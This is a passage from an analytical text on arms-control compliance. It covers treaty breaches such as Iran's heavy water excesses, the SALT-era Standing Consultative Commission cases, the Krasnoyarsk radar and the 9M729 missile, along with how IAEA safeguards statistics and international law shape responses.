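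The lack of a written allowance in the 1963 treaty did not stop leaks, and it left both governments free to decide when to object. By the 1980s Washington was treating Soviet leaks as part of a wider pattern of bad faith. A message to Congress held by the Reagan Library (1987) repeats the finding that the Soviet Union had violated the 1963 treaty but had only "likely violated" the yield limit. The finding was firmer for the breach with less military importance because debris across a border was enough to prove it. The parties could have avoided this by setting a maximum level of radioactivity at the border, but they would then have had to agree on how to measure it.

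### Iran's extra heavy water

Iran exceeded a limit on heavy water twice in 2016, by amounts that inspectors could measure almost exactly. Some reactors well suited to producing plutonium use heavy water. Under its 2015 nuclear agreement with six powers, Iran was to offer for sale abroad any heavy water beyond its needs, which were estimated at 130 tonnes until engineers had rebuilt its Arak reactor. The agreement had no margin for small excesses, and its wording left room to argue about whether 130 tonnes was a strict ceiling or only an estimate.

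In February 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitored the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, measured the country's stock of heavy water at 130.9 tonnes, 0.7 per cent over the 130-tonne limit. Iran soon shipped enough abroad to return below the limit. In November the agency measured 130.1 tonnes, less than 0.1 per cent over. Its director general, Yukiya Amano, expressed concern and asked Iran to avoid such situations, and Iran sent 11 tonnes to Oman. The other parties did not reimpose sanctions over either excess.

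This was a reasonable response to a breach with almost no military value. Iran had already removed the core of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete, so it had no reactor that could use the extra heavy water to make plutonium. It also had not hidden the excess. But unlike designers whose weapon explodes with more force than they predicted, Iran knew how fast its stock was growing and could have arranged exports earlier. Its plant could make about 16 tonnes a year, so the February excess was roughly three weeks' production and the November excess about two days'.

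A margin of 1 per cent would have covered both of Iran's heavy water excesses, but with the plant still running, Iran could have reached the new limit of 131.3 tonnes within a month, and the dispute would have resumed. Because the stock was growing, a fixed period for exporting any surplus would have worked better. Quiet correction settled the matter only until October 2017, when President Trump refused to certify the agreement to Congress and cited both excesses as evidence that Iran had violated it. He had much broader objections and would probably have refused anyway, but with an agreed margin he could not have cited the excesses as violations.

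### Error rates in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA builds error into its ordinary inspections, known as safeguards, which check that states have not diverted declared nuclear material to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors compare what a plant should have with what they find:

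missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

When the International Atomic Energy Agency compares a plant's records of nuclear material with the measured amount, the difference is seldom exactly zero, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes and filters. The agency therefore tests the difference statistically. It generally accepts a false-alarm rate of up to 5 per cent, and where it wants a high chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, it aims for 90 per cent.

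If σ is the standard error of the balance, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means raising an alarm when the apparent loss exceeds 1.64σ. A real loss must be about 2.93σ, or 1.28σ above that threshold, to have a 90 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. Inspectors can therefore detect a loss of 8 kilograms with that reliability only if σ is no more than 2.7 kilograms.

This is feasible in a small plant. If inspectors can measure 100 kilograms of plutonium to within 1 per cent, σ is 1 kilogram and they can reliably detect a loss of about 3 kilograms. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. With the same relative accuracy and one balance a year, σ is 80 kilograms, and inspectors can reliably detect only losses of about 234 kilograms or more, which is 29 significant quantities. Taking 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, would raise the chance of an alarm only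 from 5 to 6 per cent.

More frequent balances can detect smaller losses, because less material passes through the plant between them. With monthly balances, σ falls to about 7 kilograms and the detectable loss in any one month to about 20 kilograms. But even if no material is missing, twelve independent tests a year, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one alarm. The agency also relies on seals, cameras and inspectors at the site, which can reveal that someone has moved material even when the balance cannot.

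The agency can tolerate this many false alarms because an alarm leads to further checks before any accusation. Inspectors repeat measurements, look for mistakes in the records and ask the operator to explain the difference. The agency's Board of Governors decides separately whether to make a formal finding of non-compliance. In O'Neill's terms, a false alarm at this stage does little harm, so inspectors can act on much weaker evidence than a government would need before publicly accusing a rival.

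These error rates apply only to material that inspectors know about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept its declared material under safeguards while it pursued a weapons programme largely at undeclared sites, where inspectors had no material balance to check.

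## Private consultation before any response

When a plutonium plant's material accounts do not balance, inspectors already on site can measure again. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union had no such access to each other's missile sites. Their first strategic arms agreements, signed in 1972 and known as SALT I, were the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers. Each side checked the other's compliance with satellites and listening stations. When these picked up something odd, either government could ask for an explanation in the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), a private body they set up in December 1972.

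### How a suspicion became a question

Under the ABM Treaty, the SCC was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a government raise something puzzling without first claiming a breach. The SCC spent most of its time on other, practical work under the treaty, such as agreeing on how to dismantle surplus weapons.

Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Either commissioner could call an extra session or send questions between sessions. The SCC had no neutral member and could not rule on anything, so a matter closed only when the government that had raised it was satisfied or gave up.

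The Standing Consultative Commission's regulations kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The first two American commissioners defended this rule in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a secret hearing that the committee later made public. Robert Buchheim said that Soviet officials would accept almost any language in private, including the word "cheating", but resented it in public. His predecessor, Sidney Graybeal, thought privacy allowed the two sides to clear up an ambiguity before outsiders declared it a violation. He added that the rule gave neither commissioner a veto, so the United States could still publish if it judged that to be in its interest.

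On the American side, only the president could decide to raise a matter. A Defense Department paper, which the White House aide Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, sent back with President Ford's approval, gives the steps:

1. Intelligence analysts compared new information with the terms of the agreements and showed anything suspicious to a small number of officials.
2. A working group from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the National Security Council staff decided whether it raised a real question of compliance.
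3. If the matter was important or the group disagreed, it went to a panel of more senior officials from the same agencies.
4. The president decided whether to ask the Soviet side about it, either in the SCC or through diplomats, and approved the commissioner's instructions.

The United States did not raise every suspected violation with the Soviet Union. In October and November 1975, an early-warning satellite detected bursts of energy in several parts of the Soviet Union. They might have come from lasers aimed at blinding it, which would have broken the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. Analysts concluded that the energy came from large fires caused by breaks in natural gas pipelines, and the government did not raise the matter. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reported that military analysts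 found this explanation unconvincing because images from other satellites showed no natural source for such strong radiation.

O'Neill's formula for accusations helps explain why private questions are useful. If wrongly asking in private does only a ninth as much harm as leaving a breach unchallenged, a government should ask once it is 10 per cent sure of a breach, instead of waiting until it is 90 per cent sure, as in the earlier example. Even private questions reveal some of what a government can detect, however. Graybeal warned that the Soviet side might use the SCC to find out how well American intelligence worked. Buchheim advised officials to ask only about matters covered by an agreement, leave trivial ones alone and protect intelligence sources. Beyond that, he thought they had to judge each case individually.

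### Four suspicions and how they ended

A July 1979 State Department report, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed with the hearing, covers eight questions raised by the United States and six by the Soviet Union.

One of the earliest consultations concerned silos of an unfamiliar design, which American intelligence found the Soviet Union digging at its missile fields in 1973. The Interim Agreement banned any new start on fixed launchers for long-range missiles after 1 July 1972, so the silos were a plain breach if they were for missiles, and the pattern of building suggested that there might eventually be 150 of them. When President Nixon raised the matter with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that June, the Soviet government replied that the silos were hardened launch-control centres. Over the next two years the evidence increasingly supported this explanation.

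American officials still worried that someone could later convert the silos to hold missiles, and they raised this with the Soviet side in the SCC in early 1975. They had suggested a different door, or destroying the old control centres, but by early 1976 the Soviet government had not agreed to any visible change that would rule out conversion. The United States closed the matter in early 1977, nearly four years after the first signal, because the silos were by then in use as control centres. Neither side had changed anything, and time and further intelligence had mostly settled the question.

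The radar case moved faster once the United States asked about it. The Soviet Union had placed the SA-5, an anti-aircraft system, around some 110 urban areas. The ABM Treaty forbade either side to make such systems able to stop long-range missiles, or to test them "in an ABM mode". During 1973 American monitors began to pick up a signal like the SA-5 radar's during Soviet missile tests, and by early 1975 they were reasonably confident that the radar was tracking the missiles in flight. This might have been a first step towards turning air defences into a nationwide missile defence, or the radar might have been measuring the missiles' paths for the test range, a use the United States had said in 1972 it would accept.

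The American commissioner raised the issue of the radar in February 1975, and American monitors did not detect the tracking again after the end of that month. At the spring session the Soviet side denied having tested any air-defence radar in a forbidden way. Washington declared the matter closed in late April, less than three months after raising it. The halt is weak evidence of the motive, since the Soviet government might have given up an innocent but useful measurement to avoid a quarrel, or stopped a deliberate violation because it had been noticed. According to the Defense Department paper that Connor returned, the Soviet Union had other radars that could have made the measurement without causing suspicion, which counts somewhat against the innocent explanation.

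In the third case, the Soviet government admitted a violation. The Interim Agreement let it put more missiles on submarines if it dismantled older launchers on land. The SCC's 1974 procedures required dismantling to begin by the time the new submarine left for sea trials and to finish within four months. By about 1 March 1976 the Soviet Union should have dismantled 51 launchers, but it had finished only eight, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976). Either it was trying to keep its old missiles along with the new ones, or it had fallen behind on a laborious job that included removing silo doors, launch tubes and fuel tanks.

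Washington had decided to ask about the delay, but before it did, the Soviet side acknowledged that 41 launchers were late, citing technical problems. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement missiles begin sea trials until then. Howard Stoertz, a senior CIA analyst, told the senators that only the highest Soviet leaders could have authorised such an admission. The Soviet government accepted a penalty for its own lapse, as a player of contrite tit-for-tat would.

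The State Department reported that the Soviet Union had met both conditions. The next new submarine on the CIA's list did not go out until early June, but the dismantling was less complete than the department's report suggests. By October, 67 launchers were due, and the CIA could confirm full dismantling of only 39, fewer than the 51 that the Soviet government had declared finished on 1 June. Work on another 20 was essentially complete, though some equipment remained at the sites. Even so, American intelligence had no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. By that measure, the breach concerned only the lateness and thoroughness of the dismantling, and the Soviet Union had dealt with the militarily important part about three months after missing the deadline.

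In the fourth case, the United States was the suspect. It had covered its Minuteman missile silos with shelters during building work since 1962. In 1973 it began using shelters of about 250 square metres, nearly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. To Soviet analysts, a large shelter might have been hiding work on a forbidden missile. The United States said that the shelters protected concrete and welds from the weather, and that each stayed in place for at most four weeks.

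The Soviet government complained about the shelters through diplomats in 1973 and in the SCC in January 1975. The United States cut their size by almost half in early 1977, but the Soviet side said that they still got in the way of its satellites. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, about six years after the first complaint. It knew that the shelters had an innocent purpose, yet it took far longer to stop using them than the Soviet Union took to switch off the radar, so a slow response to a complaint is weak evidence of guilt.

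### The meeting of 5 March 1975

Three of these cases were still open when President Ford met his advisers early on 5 March 1975. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger was about to testify to Senator Henry Jackson. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger thought Jackson was using doubts about SALT I to build a case against the next agreement. The minutes of the National Security Council (1975) record how Ford and his advisers judged the evidence, although censors have removed many of the technical details.

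William Colby, the director of the CIA, called the radar the closest thing to a technical violation. Schlesinger suggested that its use might have been an accident, because radar operators learn to look at every target and this operator had probably switched the radar on whenever something appeared. Ford asked whether an operator would do that even with a missile he knew to be Soviet, and Colby answered that the pattern was more regular than that. Regular use made an accident less likely, but it didn't show whether the purpose was innocent, since a test range and a secret weapons programme would each have needed a series of measurements. Schlesinger concluded that it was "a true ambiguity", and his deputy, William Clements, remarked that the United States could easily have done something similar.

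When they turned to the silos, Colby said that converting one to hold a missile would take about six months, and Ford asked whether the United States would notice. A government that can detect a coming breach in time to respond does not have to settle the question of intent. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that the Soviet Union had put in tunnels, underground buildings and extensive electronics, all of them expensive. These were good evidence for the innocent explanation, because a control centre would need them and a disguised missile silo would not. Colby still conceded that nobody could prove the silos would never hold missiles.

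Kissinger was uneasy about the American shelters because, if the Soviet Union had done the same, "all hell would break loose". Brown said contractors could take the roofs off in daylight and good weather for about $750,000. Fred Iklé, head of the arms control agency, thought the shelters were not needed at all.

President Ford concluded that these were ambiguities that his officials could handle. Kissinger thought they were the natural result of running a large and complicated nuclear force. Both had a political reason to think so, since Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of a new treaty at Vladivostok a few months earlier. But Schlesinger said Soviet concealment at test sites and shipyards violated the spirit of the agreement, and the group decided to keep watching it.

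### What secrecy hid

Critics of the SCC objected first to its privacy. Voters and most members of Congress heard only that officials had resolved every question, and had to take this on trust. Senator Edmund Muskie said at the 1979 hearing that people more readily believe a specific charge that nobody answers than a general assurance. The Defense Department had already admitted in its 1976 paper that restricting access to the facts might have fed rumours and been "somewhat self-defeating".

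The critics' strongest evidence comes from inside the government. In September 1976, with dismantling still incomplete, officials were preparing instructions for the next SCC session. The CIA's *US Posture Toward Soviets on SALT Compliance Issues* (1976) records a plan to discuss dismantling without listing it on the agenda as a compliance issue. Its author thought the aim was partly to let officials say, if asked, that they were not discussing compliance issues with the Soviet Union. Senator John Glenn feared that an administration that had spent heavily on promoting a treaty would be reluctant to report violations of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that anyone who wanted a treaty to survive would raise a problem early, before it got worse.

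Buchheim replied that Congress did know, since six committees received a record of every understanding the commissioners reached. Under questioning, however, he conceded that as far as he knew the committees did not see the minutes of the American working group or learn when it had decided against raising something. Congress therefore lacked information where Glenn's worry was most plausible. The government could have fixed this by telling a few cleared legislators about the questions it chose not to ask, without publishing anything that would embarrass the Soviet side.

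### What the Soviet side kept

The other complaint was that consultation came too late and let the violator keep what it had gained. The Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviet Union had carried out more than a dozen radar tests before the United States objected, enough to collect the data it wanted. In the earlier payoff table, a cheater gains 2 in each period before anyone questions it, and it keeps those gains if it only has to stop. Even prompt consultation therefore cannot deter a state that expects no other consequence.

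How much this matters depends on what the breach produces. Dismantling an extra launcher removes most of the gain, but test data stay useful after the tests end. The State Department answered that the radar data would not have been enough to develop an anti-missile version of the SA-5, which would also have needed much more testing, of a different kind, and visible changes to the rest of the system. American monitors had seen no such changes. In the launcher case, the United States got slightly more than a return to compliance, because the halt to sea trials delayed the submarines for which the Soviet Union was giving up its old missiles.

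Consulting first also delays retaliation when a breach is real. Suppose a consultation takes one period, during which the state that suspects a breach keeps complying. If the breach is real, that state receives −3 in that period instead of the −1 it would get by retaliating, a loss of 2. If the breach is a false alarm, consulting avoids a feud under tit-for-tat that would lower the state's payoff by an average of 1 per period. When the two possibilities are equally likely, consulting is better if the feud would last more than two periods. When a real breach is 80 per cent likely, the feud would have to last more than eight. Consultation is therefore most useful when the evidence is weak and mistaken retaliation would start a long feud. It becomes hard to justify if the other side can prolong the talks while continuing the breach.

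The Soviet Union complied with the Interim Agreement when it deployed the SS-19 missile. The agreement froze launchers for "heavy" missiles, and in 1972 the United States had declared that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the existing "light" ones as heavy. Soviet negotiators refused to agree to this definition. The SS-19's volume was about 50 per cent greater than that of the light missile it replaced, but Kissinger told the National Security Council that it was legal, and the Heritage Foundation accepted that it broke only the American idea of the agreement's spirit. The Standing Consultative Commission dropped the question in April 1975 because negotiators were already discussing it in the talks on a second treaty, SALT II, where they eventually chose a definition of "light" that included the SS-19.

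The SS-19 dispute was about wording, so no Soviet explanation could have resolved it. The SCC could settle such disputes only when both sides were willing to agree on a rule. They did so after the Soviet Union installed a new missile-defence radar on the Kamchatka peninsula in 1975, which raised the question of whether the area counted as a permitted test range. The two sides agreed that it did, that the Soviet Union had only one other, and that any new range would need agreement. Buchheim nevertheless told the senators that in every case either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had eased American concerns, although neither was true of the SS-19.

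Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who ran or supervised the SCC. Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, notes that its secrecy lets outsiders see only a little of what it did. Documents made public since then confirm the main facts of the four cases, including some that embarrassed Washington, but they cannot show how many breaches went unnoticed.

### Public charges and later commissions

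In the 1980s, the Reagan administration began publicly accusing the Soviet Union of violating arms control agreements. The journalist Pringle, in *Reagan's accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty*, saw this as a departure from a decade of very successful secret dispute settlement. The administration did not abandon the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), and in *National Security Decision Directive 260* President Reagan pointed to extensive exchanges there about Soviet non-compliance. But Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, finds that Washington heavily downplayed the SCC between 1981 and 1985, and that public allegations of cheating made useful discussion harder.

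Private talks were also producing less by then. They had not settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the question about air defences had returned. In *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, Symms (1985) urged Reagan to declare a definite violation where the government had found it only "highly probable" that the Soviet Union was testing air-defence and missile-defence components together. Publicity probably weakened the SCC, and the SCC's failure to give governments answers probably led them to go public, though it is hard to separate the two effects.

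Later treaties also set up commissions. The INF Treaty of 1987 created a Special Verification Commission, which met when either side asked. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a Bilateral Consultative Commission that was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Both treaties also provided for on-site inspections, so inspectors could answer some questions of fact that the SCC's members could only discuss. The INF Treaty's commission still failed to resolve the dispute over Russia's new missile before the treaty ended in 2019.

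None of the three commissions still meets. The SCC lost its purpose when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. The New START commission last met in October 2021. Russia postponed the session planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. The treaty expired in February 2026. If the United States or Russia notices something odd at the other's missile fields, it must now raise the matter through ordinary diplomatic channels, as Nixon did with the silos in 1973.

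## Choosing a response, and telling accidents from a pattern

If consultation produces no convincing explanation, the government that raised the question must decide how to respond to a breach it now believes is real. It can let the matter rest, press for a correction, stop performing some of its own duties or leave the treaty. It needs a legal basis for either of the last two, and under the legal rules it matters little whether the breach was an accident.

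### What the law allows

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) contains the main rules on ending a treaty after a breach. Under Article 60, if one side commits a "material breach" of a two-party treaty, the other may suspend or end it. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The article does not mention intent or the size of the breach. Read literally, it makes a 501st launcher a material breach of a treaty whose purpose is to limit each side to 500, even if the excess results from a clerk's mistake.

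The rules are stricter for treaties with many parties. The other parties can end such a treaty only by unanimous agreement, though a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own duties if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, because one state's secret arsenal threatens all the others.

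Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a government that wants to suspend or end a treaty must notify the other parties in writing and normally wait at least three months. While a treaty is suspended, the parties must not do anything that would make it harder to resume. The United States never ratified the convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

A state can also answer a lesser breach with a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that the law permits as a proportionate response. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The injured state must also ask for compliance first, choose reversible measures where possible, and stop when the violator complies. The official commentary adds that a countermeasure is more likely to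 be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one.

| Response | What justifies it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending or ending the treaty | A material breach | Written notice, normally at least three months ahead |
| Countermeasure | Any breach | Proportionate, reversible where possible, ends when the breach ends |
| Withdrawal under the treaty's own clause | Usually a threat to the state's "supreme interests"; no breach needed | Notice, six months under the ABM and INF treaties |

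It is hard to judge whether a response is proportionate. In 1978 arbitrators considered a dispute in which France had stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States had responded by moving to bar some French flights to Los Angeles. A United Nations compilation quotes their finding that the American measures did not appear "clearly disproportionate", though they could judge this only very approximately. It would be even harder to decide how many extra launchers would be a fair response to a forbidden radar.

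The same compilation cites an older award that shows the danger of retaliating for an accident. In October 1914 a German party crossed into Angola, a colony of neutral Portugal, for talks. A poor interpreter caused a misunderstanding at the frontier post of Naulilaa, and Portuguese soldiers killed three Germans. German troops then attacked several Portuguese posts. In 1928 arbitrators ruled that Portugal had not acted unlawfully, that Germany had not asked for redress before attacking, and that its attacks were out of all proportion to the incident.

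A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If it acts on a false alarm, its response is itself a breach, and the other side may lawfully respond in turn. Two governments can therefore fall into a tit-for-tat feud while each believes it is acting lawfully.

International law also excuses some breaches. A state can plead force majeure when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply, such as when a storm blows a military aircraft into a closed zone. It can plead distress when the person who breaks the rule has no other reasonable way to save lives in their care, such as when a pilot chooses to land in the zone because an engine has failed. Neither excuse covers negligence, and a state answers for its soldiers even when they disobey orders. The battalion commander who misread a map has therefore put his government in breach, and forgiving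 the breach is usually a political choice.

### Must every breach bring a response?

Fred Iklé had argued in his RAND study that detection deters violations only if it leads to consequences that harm the violator. He developed the case for responding in a 1961 article, *After Detection—What?* He warned that a violator can blame a subordinate, offer new talks or dispute evidence that its accuser is unwilling to publish. The injured government may welcome such excuses, because responding means admitting that its treaty has failed and asking voters to pay for weapons. Iklé's example was Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders knew that Germany was rearming but feared that voters would not accept British rearmament. He concluded that a government should not sign a treaty unless it would be politically and militarily able to respond to a violation.

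The Reagan administration went further and demanded strict compliance, the position that a state must treat every breach, however small, as a violation and respond to it. O'Neill quotes the president's 1985 report to Congress, which called strict compliance with all provisions "fundamental" and said the administration would accept nothing less. Everard traces the harder American line partly to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group founded in 1976 that considered détente an illusion and supplied many officials to the administration.

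The Kennedy, Nixon and Carter administrations had instead asked whether verification would reveal any militarily significant cheating in time for a response. As the Heritage Foundation reported in 1978, the State Department conceded that some cheating might go undetected under the planned SALT II treaty, but said that any violation large enough to change the nuclear balance would be detected in time. The United States could then build more weapons or leave the treaty. On this view, retaliating over a few late reports would give up real limits on the other side's weapons for the sake of a principle.

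The Heritage Foundation objected that small breaches reveal what a government thinks it can get away with. It cited reports that the Soviet Union had 64 missile submarines at sea when the limit was 62, an excess the Carter administration excused because the extra boats had not begun sea trials. The objection is sound in principle, but small breaches are usually weak evidence. Suppose honest states commit a minor breach in 50 per cent of years, and states planning a major violation do so in 80 per cent. If the initial probability that a state is planning a major violation is 10 per cent, a minor breach raises it only to about 15 per cent.

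Strict compliance also becomes harder as treaties and monitoring improve. O'Neill points out that, with better surveillance, a government that once complained about the number of missiles may start complaining about their details. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications in the first twelve years of New START. If clerks had made one mistake in every thousand, a strict government would have had to respond to 25 violations from paperwork alone.

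A government can avoid much of this difficulty by raising every breach privately but retaliating only against those that are large, repeated or uncorrected. This meets part of Iklé's concern, since the other side learns that the government noticed the breach.

### Whether good compliance means that treaties work

Chayes and Chayes doubted that retaliation should be central. They reasoned that governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests, build bureaucracies around them and usually find it easier to comply than to recalculate the advantages every day. If most breaches come from unclear texts, limited capacity or delays in putting new rules into effect, punishment does not address the cause. The parties would do better to clarify the text, exchange information and help the state that has fallen behind. In their view, a treaty needs only enough compliance to protect the interests it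 serves.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied that a good compliance record may only show that treaties require little. They defined the depth of an agreement as how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done without one. States will comply perfectly with a treaty that bans a weapon nobody wants, even without enforcement. Anyone who judges by such treaties may wrongly conclude that deeper ones need no enforcement either.

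Deeper arms cuts can require longer suspensions to deter cheating, as an invented example shows. Suppose a treaty that removes *x* hundred launchers from each side is worth 2*x* a year to each side, and secretly keeping the launchers brings a single gain of 2*x*². The gain grows faster than the treaty's value because hidden launchers matter more when the other side has fewer. If detection is certain and the state cares about the future as much as the present, suspending the treaty for *x* years cancels the gain. Six months is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 50 launchers, but a cut of 300 requires three years, or six if monitoring catches only half of all cheats.

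A deeper treaty also places more demands on a state's engineers, budgets and record-keepers, so it should produce more accidental breaches as well as more temptation to cheat. More breaches under deeper treaties would therefore fit both theories. A better test is whether a breach continues after the parties have clarified the text and the violator clearly has the means to comply. If it does, more explanation and assistance will probably not end it.

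### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because radars deep inside a country might also guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood about 750 kilometres from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and faced north-east across several thousand kilometres of Soviet territory.

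The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty exempted. This was hard to believe because the radar closely resembled a known early-warning radar at Pechora in northern Russia and pointed towards a part of the horizon from which American submarine missiles might come. A space-tracking radar would normally cover more of the sky overhead. In January 1984 the Reagan administration called the Soviet radar "almost certainly" a violation, and a year later it dropped the words "almost certainly".

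Washington raised the radar in the SCC, complained in public and demanded that the Soviet Union tear it down, but did not suspend the ABM Treaty. In 1986 it exceeded the limits of SALT II, which it had never ratified, by fitting another bomber with cruise missiles. It justified this by Soviet violations in general, and O'Neill notes that it acknowledged the step as a deliberate choice. Exceeding the limits gave the Soviet side a complaint of its own, and there is little sign that it hastened a settlement over the radar.

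The Soviet position changed gradually under Mikhail Gorbachev. In September 1987 Soviet officials let three members of the US Congress and their advisers walk through the unfinished radar building, and the next month they halted construction. Moscow still tried to link the radar to its complaints about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. At a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the United States said it might have to declare a material breach and would not conclude a new treaty on long-range weapons while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it without conditions. The following month he told the Soviet parliament that the radar, which was the size of an Egyptian pyramid, had openly violated the treaty.

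The breach was deliberate, but its purpose was less alarming than many Americans had feared. Savelyev and Detinov, who had both worked on arms control in Moscow, attributed the choice of site largely to cost in *The Big Five*, a 1995 book about Soviet decision-making. The military wanted to close a gap in its warning coverage, and building at a legal site would have been more expensive because it would have been on permafrost in the remote north. A government can therefore knowingly break a treaty without planning to destroy it.

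The case partly supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Although the text was clear and the Soviet Union had the means to comply, the breach continued through six years of discussion and ended only when a new treaty depended on ending it. But the pressure coincided with a new Soviet leadership that wanted better relations, so the threat alone may not have been enough. Waiting did the United States little harm because the radar never came into operation, and once it was dismantled, the Soviet Union had gained nothing from the violation.

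### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, which made it a deep agreement by the standard of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Its on-site inspections ended in 2001, as planned. Russia then developed a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, that the United States said could fly much farther than 500 kilometres.

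Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had used an exception in the treaty to hide the violation. The treaty allowed a state to test a missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each series could look lawful on its own, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

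The United States raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly found Russia in violation in July 2014. For more than three years it did not publicly name the missile, partly to protect its sources, and Russian officials said they did not know which one it meant. Russia had begun deploying the missile by early 2017. Late that year, after Washington had given the missile's Russian designation, Moscow acknowledged that it existed but denied that its range broke the treaty. Russia also made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

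The United States strengthened its response in stages. In December 2017 it announced sanctions on companies involved in the programme and began research on a ground-launched missile, which the treaty allowed as long as there were no flight tests. A year later it declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container and gave the missile's range as 480 kilometres, but the display could not establish the range. The United States suspended its obligations in February and withdrew in August, when the treaty's six-month notice period ended.

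Sixty days is less than the Vienna Convention's normal three months, but Russia was unlikely to be surprised after nearly six years of complaints. Russia gained more from those years than the Soviet Union had from the years of argument over Krasnoyarsk, because it finished its tests and deployed the missile while the talks continued. The American withdrawal did not undo those gains, and it freed Russia to deploy such missiles openly. Iklé's warning applies because the complaints did not threaten anything that Moscow valued more than the missile. A stronger early response might have changed that, but nobody knows what Russia would have accepted in exchange for giving up the missile.

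### What would have exposed the pattern sooner

Several weak pieces of evidence, taken together, may be more informative than the single decisive piece a suspicious government often waits for. In the 9M729 case, a long flight from a fixed launcher was only weak evidence of a violation, and so was a short flight from a mobile one. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all governments seeking a banned missile would test the same missile in both ways, but only one compliant programme in a hundred would. Observing both tests would then have a likelihood ratio of 50 and raise the estimated probability of a violation from 10 per cent to 85 per cent. Analysts can draw this inference only if they know that both flights involved the same missile. A rule requiring each side to announce fixed-launcher tests and identify the missile would have made the match easier to establish, or forced Russia to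 lie about something that could be checked.

It was clear from the start that the Krasnoyarsk radar could hardly be an accident. A subordinate might move a launcher two kilometres too far by mistake, but building a giant radar takes a budget, a ministry and years of work. The only innocent explanation left was the Soviet claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space. Analysts could test this claim by comparing the radar with what a space-tracking radar would look like, and it did not match. American officials had used a similar test in the 1970s, when they looked for tunnels and electronics at puzzling Soviet silos and found that the silos fit the Soviet explanation.

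A conspicuous breach can also seem innocent, because a cheat would choose something easier to hide. O'Neill discusses this kind of argument using a flash that an American satellite recorded off southern Africa in 1979, which resembled a nuclear explosion. Some people thought the rough ocean there made a test unlikely, though others might reply that an unlikely site was a good place to hide one. In O'Neill's model, cheating is less likely when it has greater drawbacks, and the observer should then demand more evidence before accusing. The Soviet government's readiness to build its radar where satellites would see it was therefore a reason to examine its explanation carefully, but the radar's location and direction were strong enough evidence of a violation to outweigh this.

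The clarity of a breach is a poor guide to its importance, as can be seen in the twelve American accusations of 1987 that O'Neill sorted. The disputes over facts concerned mobile missile-defence equipment, the size of underground tests, whether the Soviet Union had dismantled certain bombers, the use of toxins in Cambodia and of chemical weapons in Afghanistan, and an outbreak of anthrax at Sverdlovsk in 1979. The disputes over wording included how much encryption of missile test data SALT II allowed. The charges over the SS-25 missile and the SA-12 air-defence system involved both facts and wording, and one about operating air and missile defences together depended on a secret understanding.

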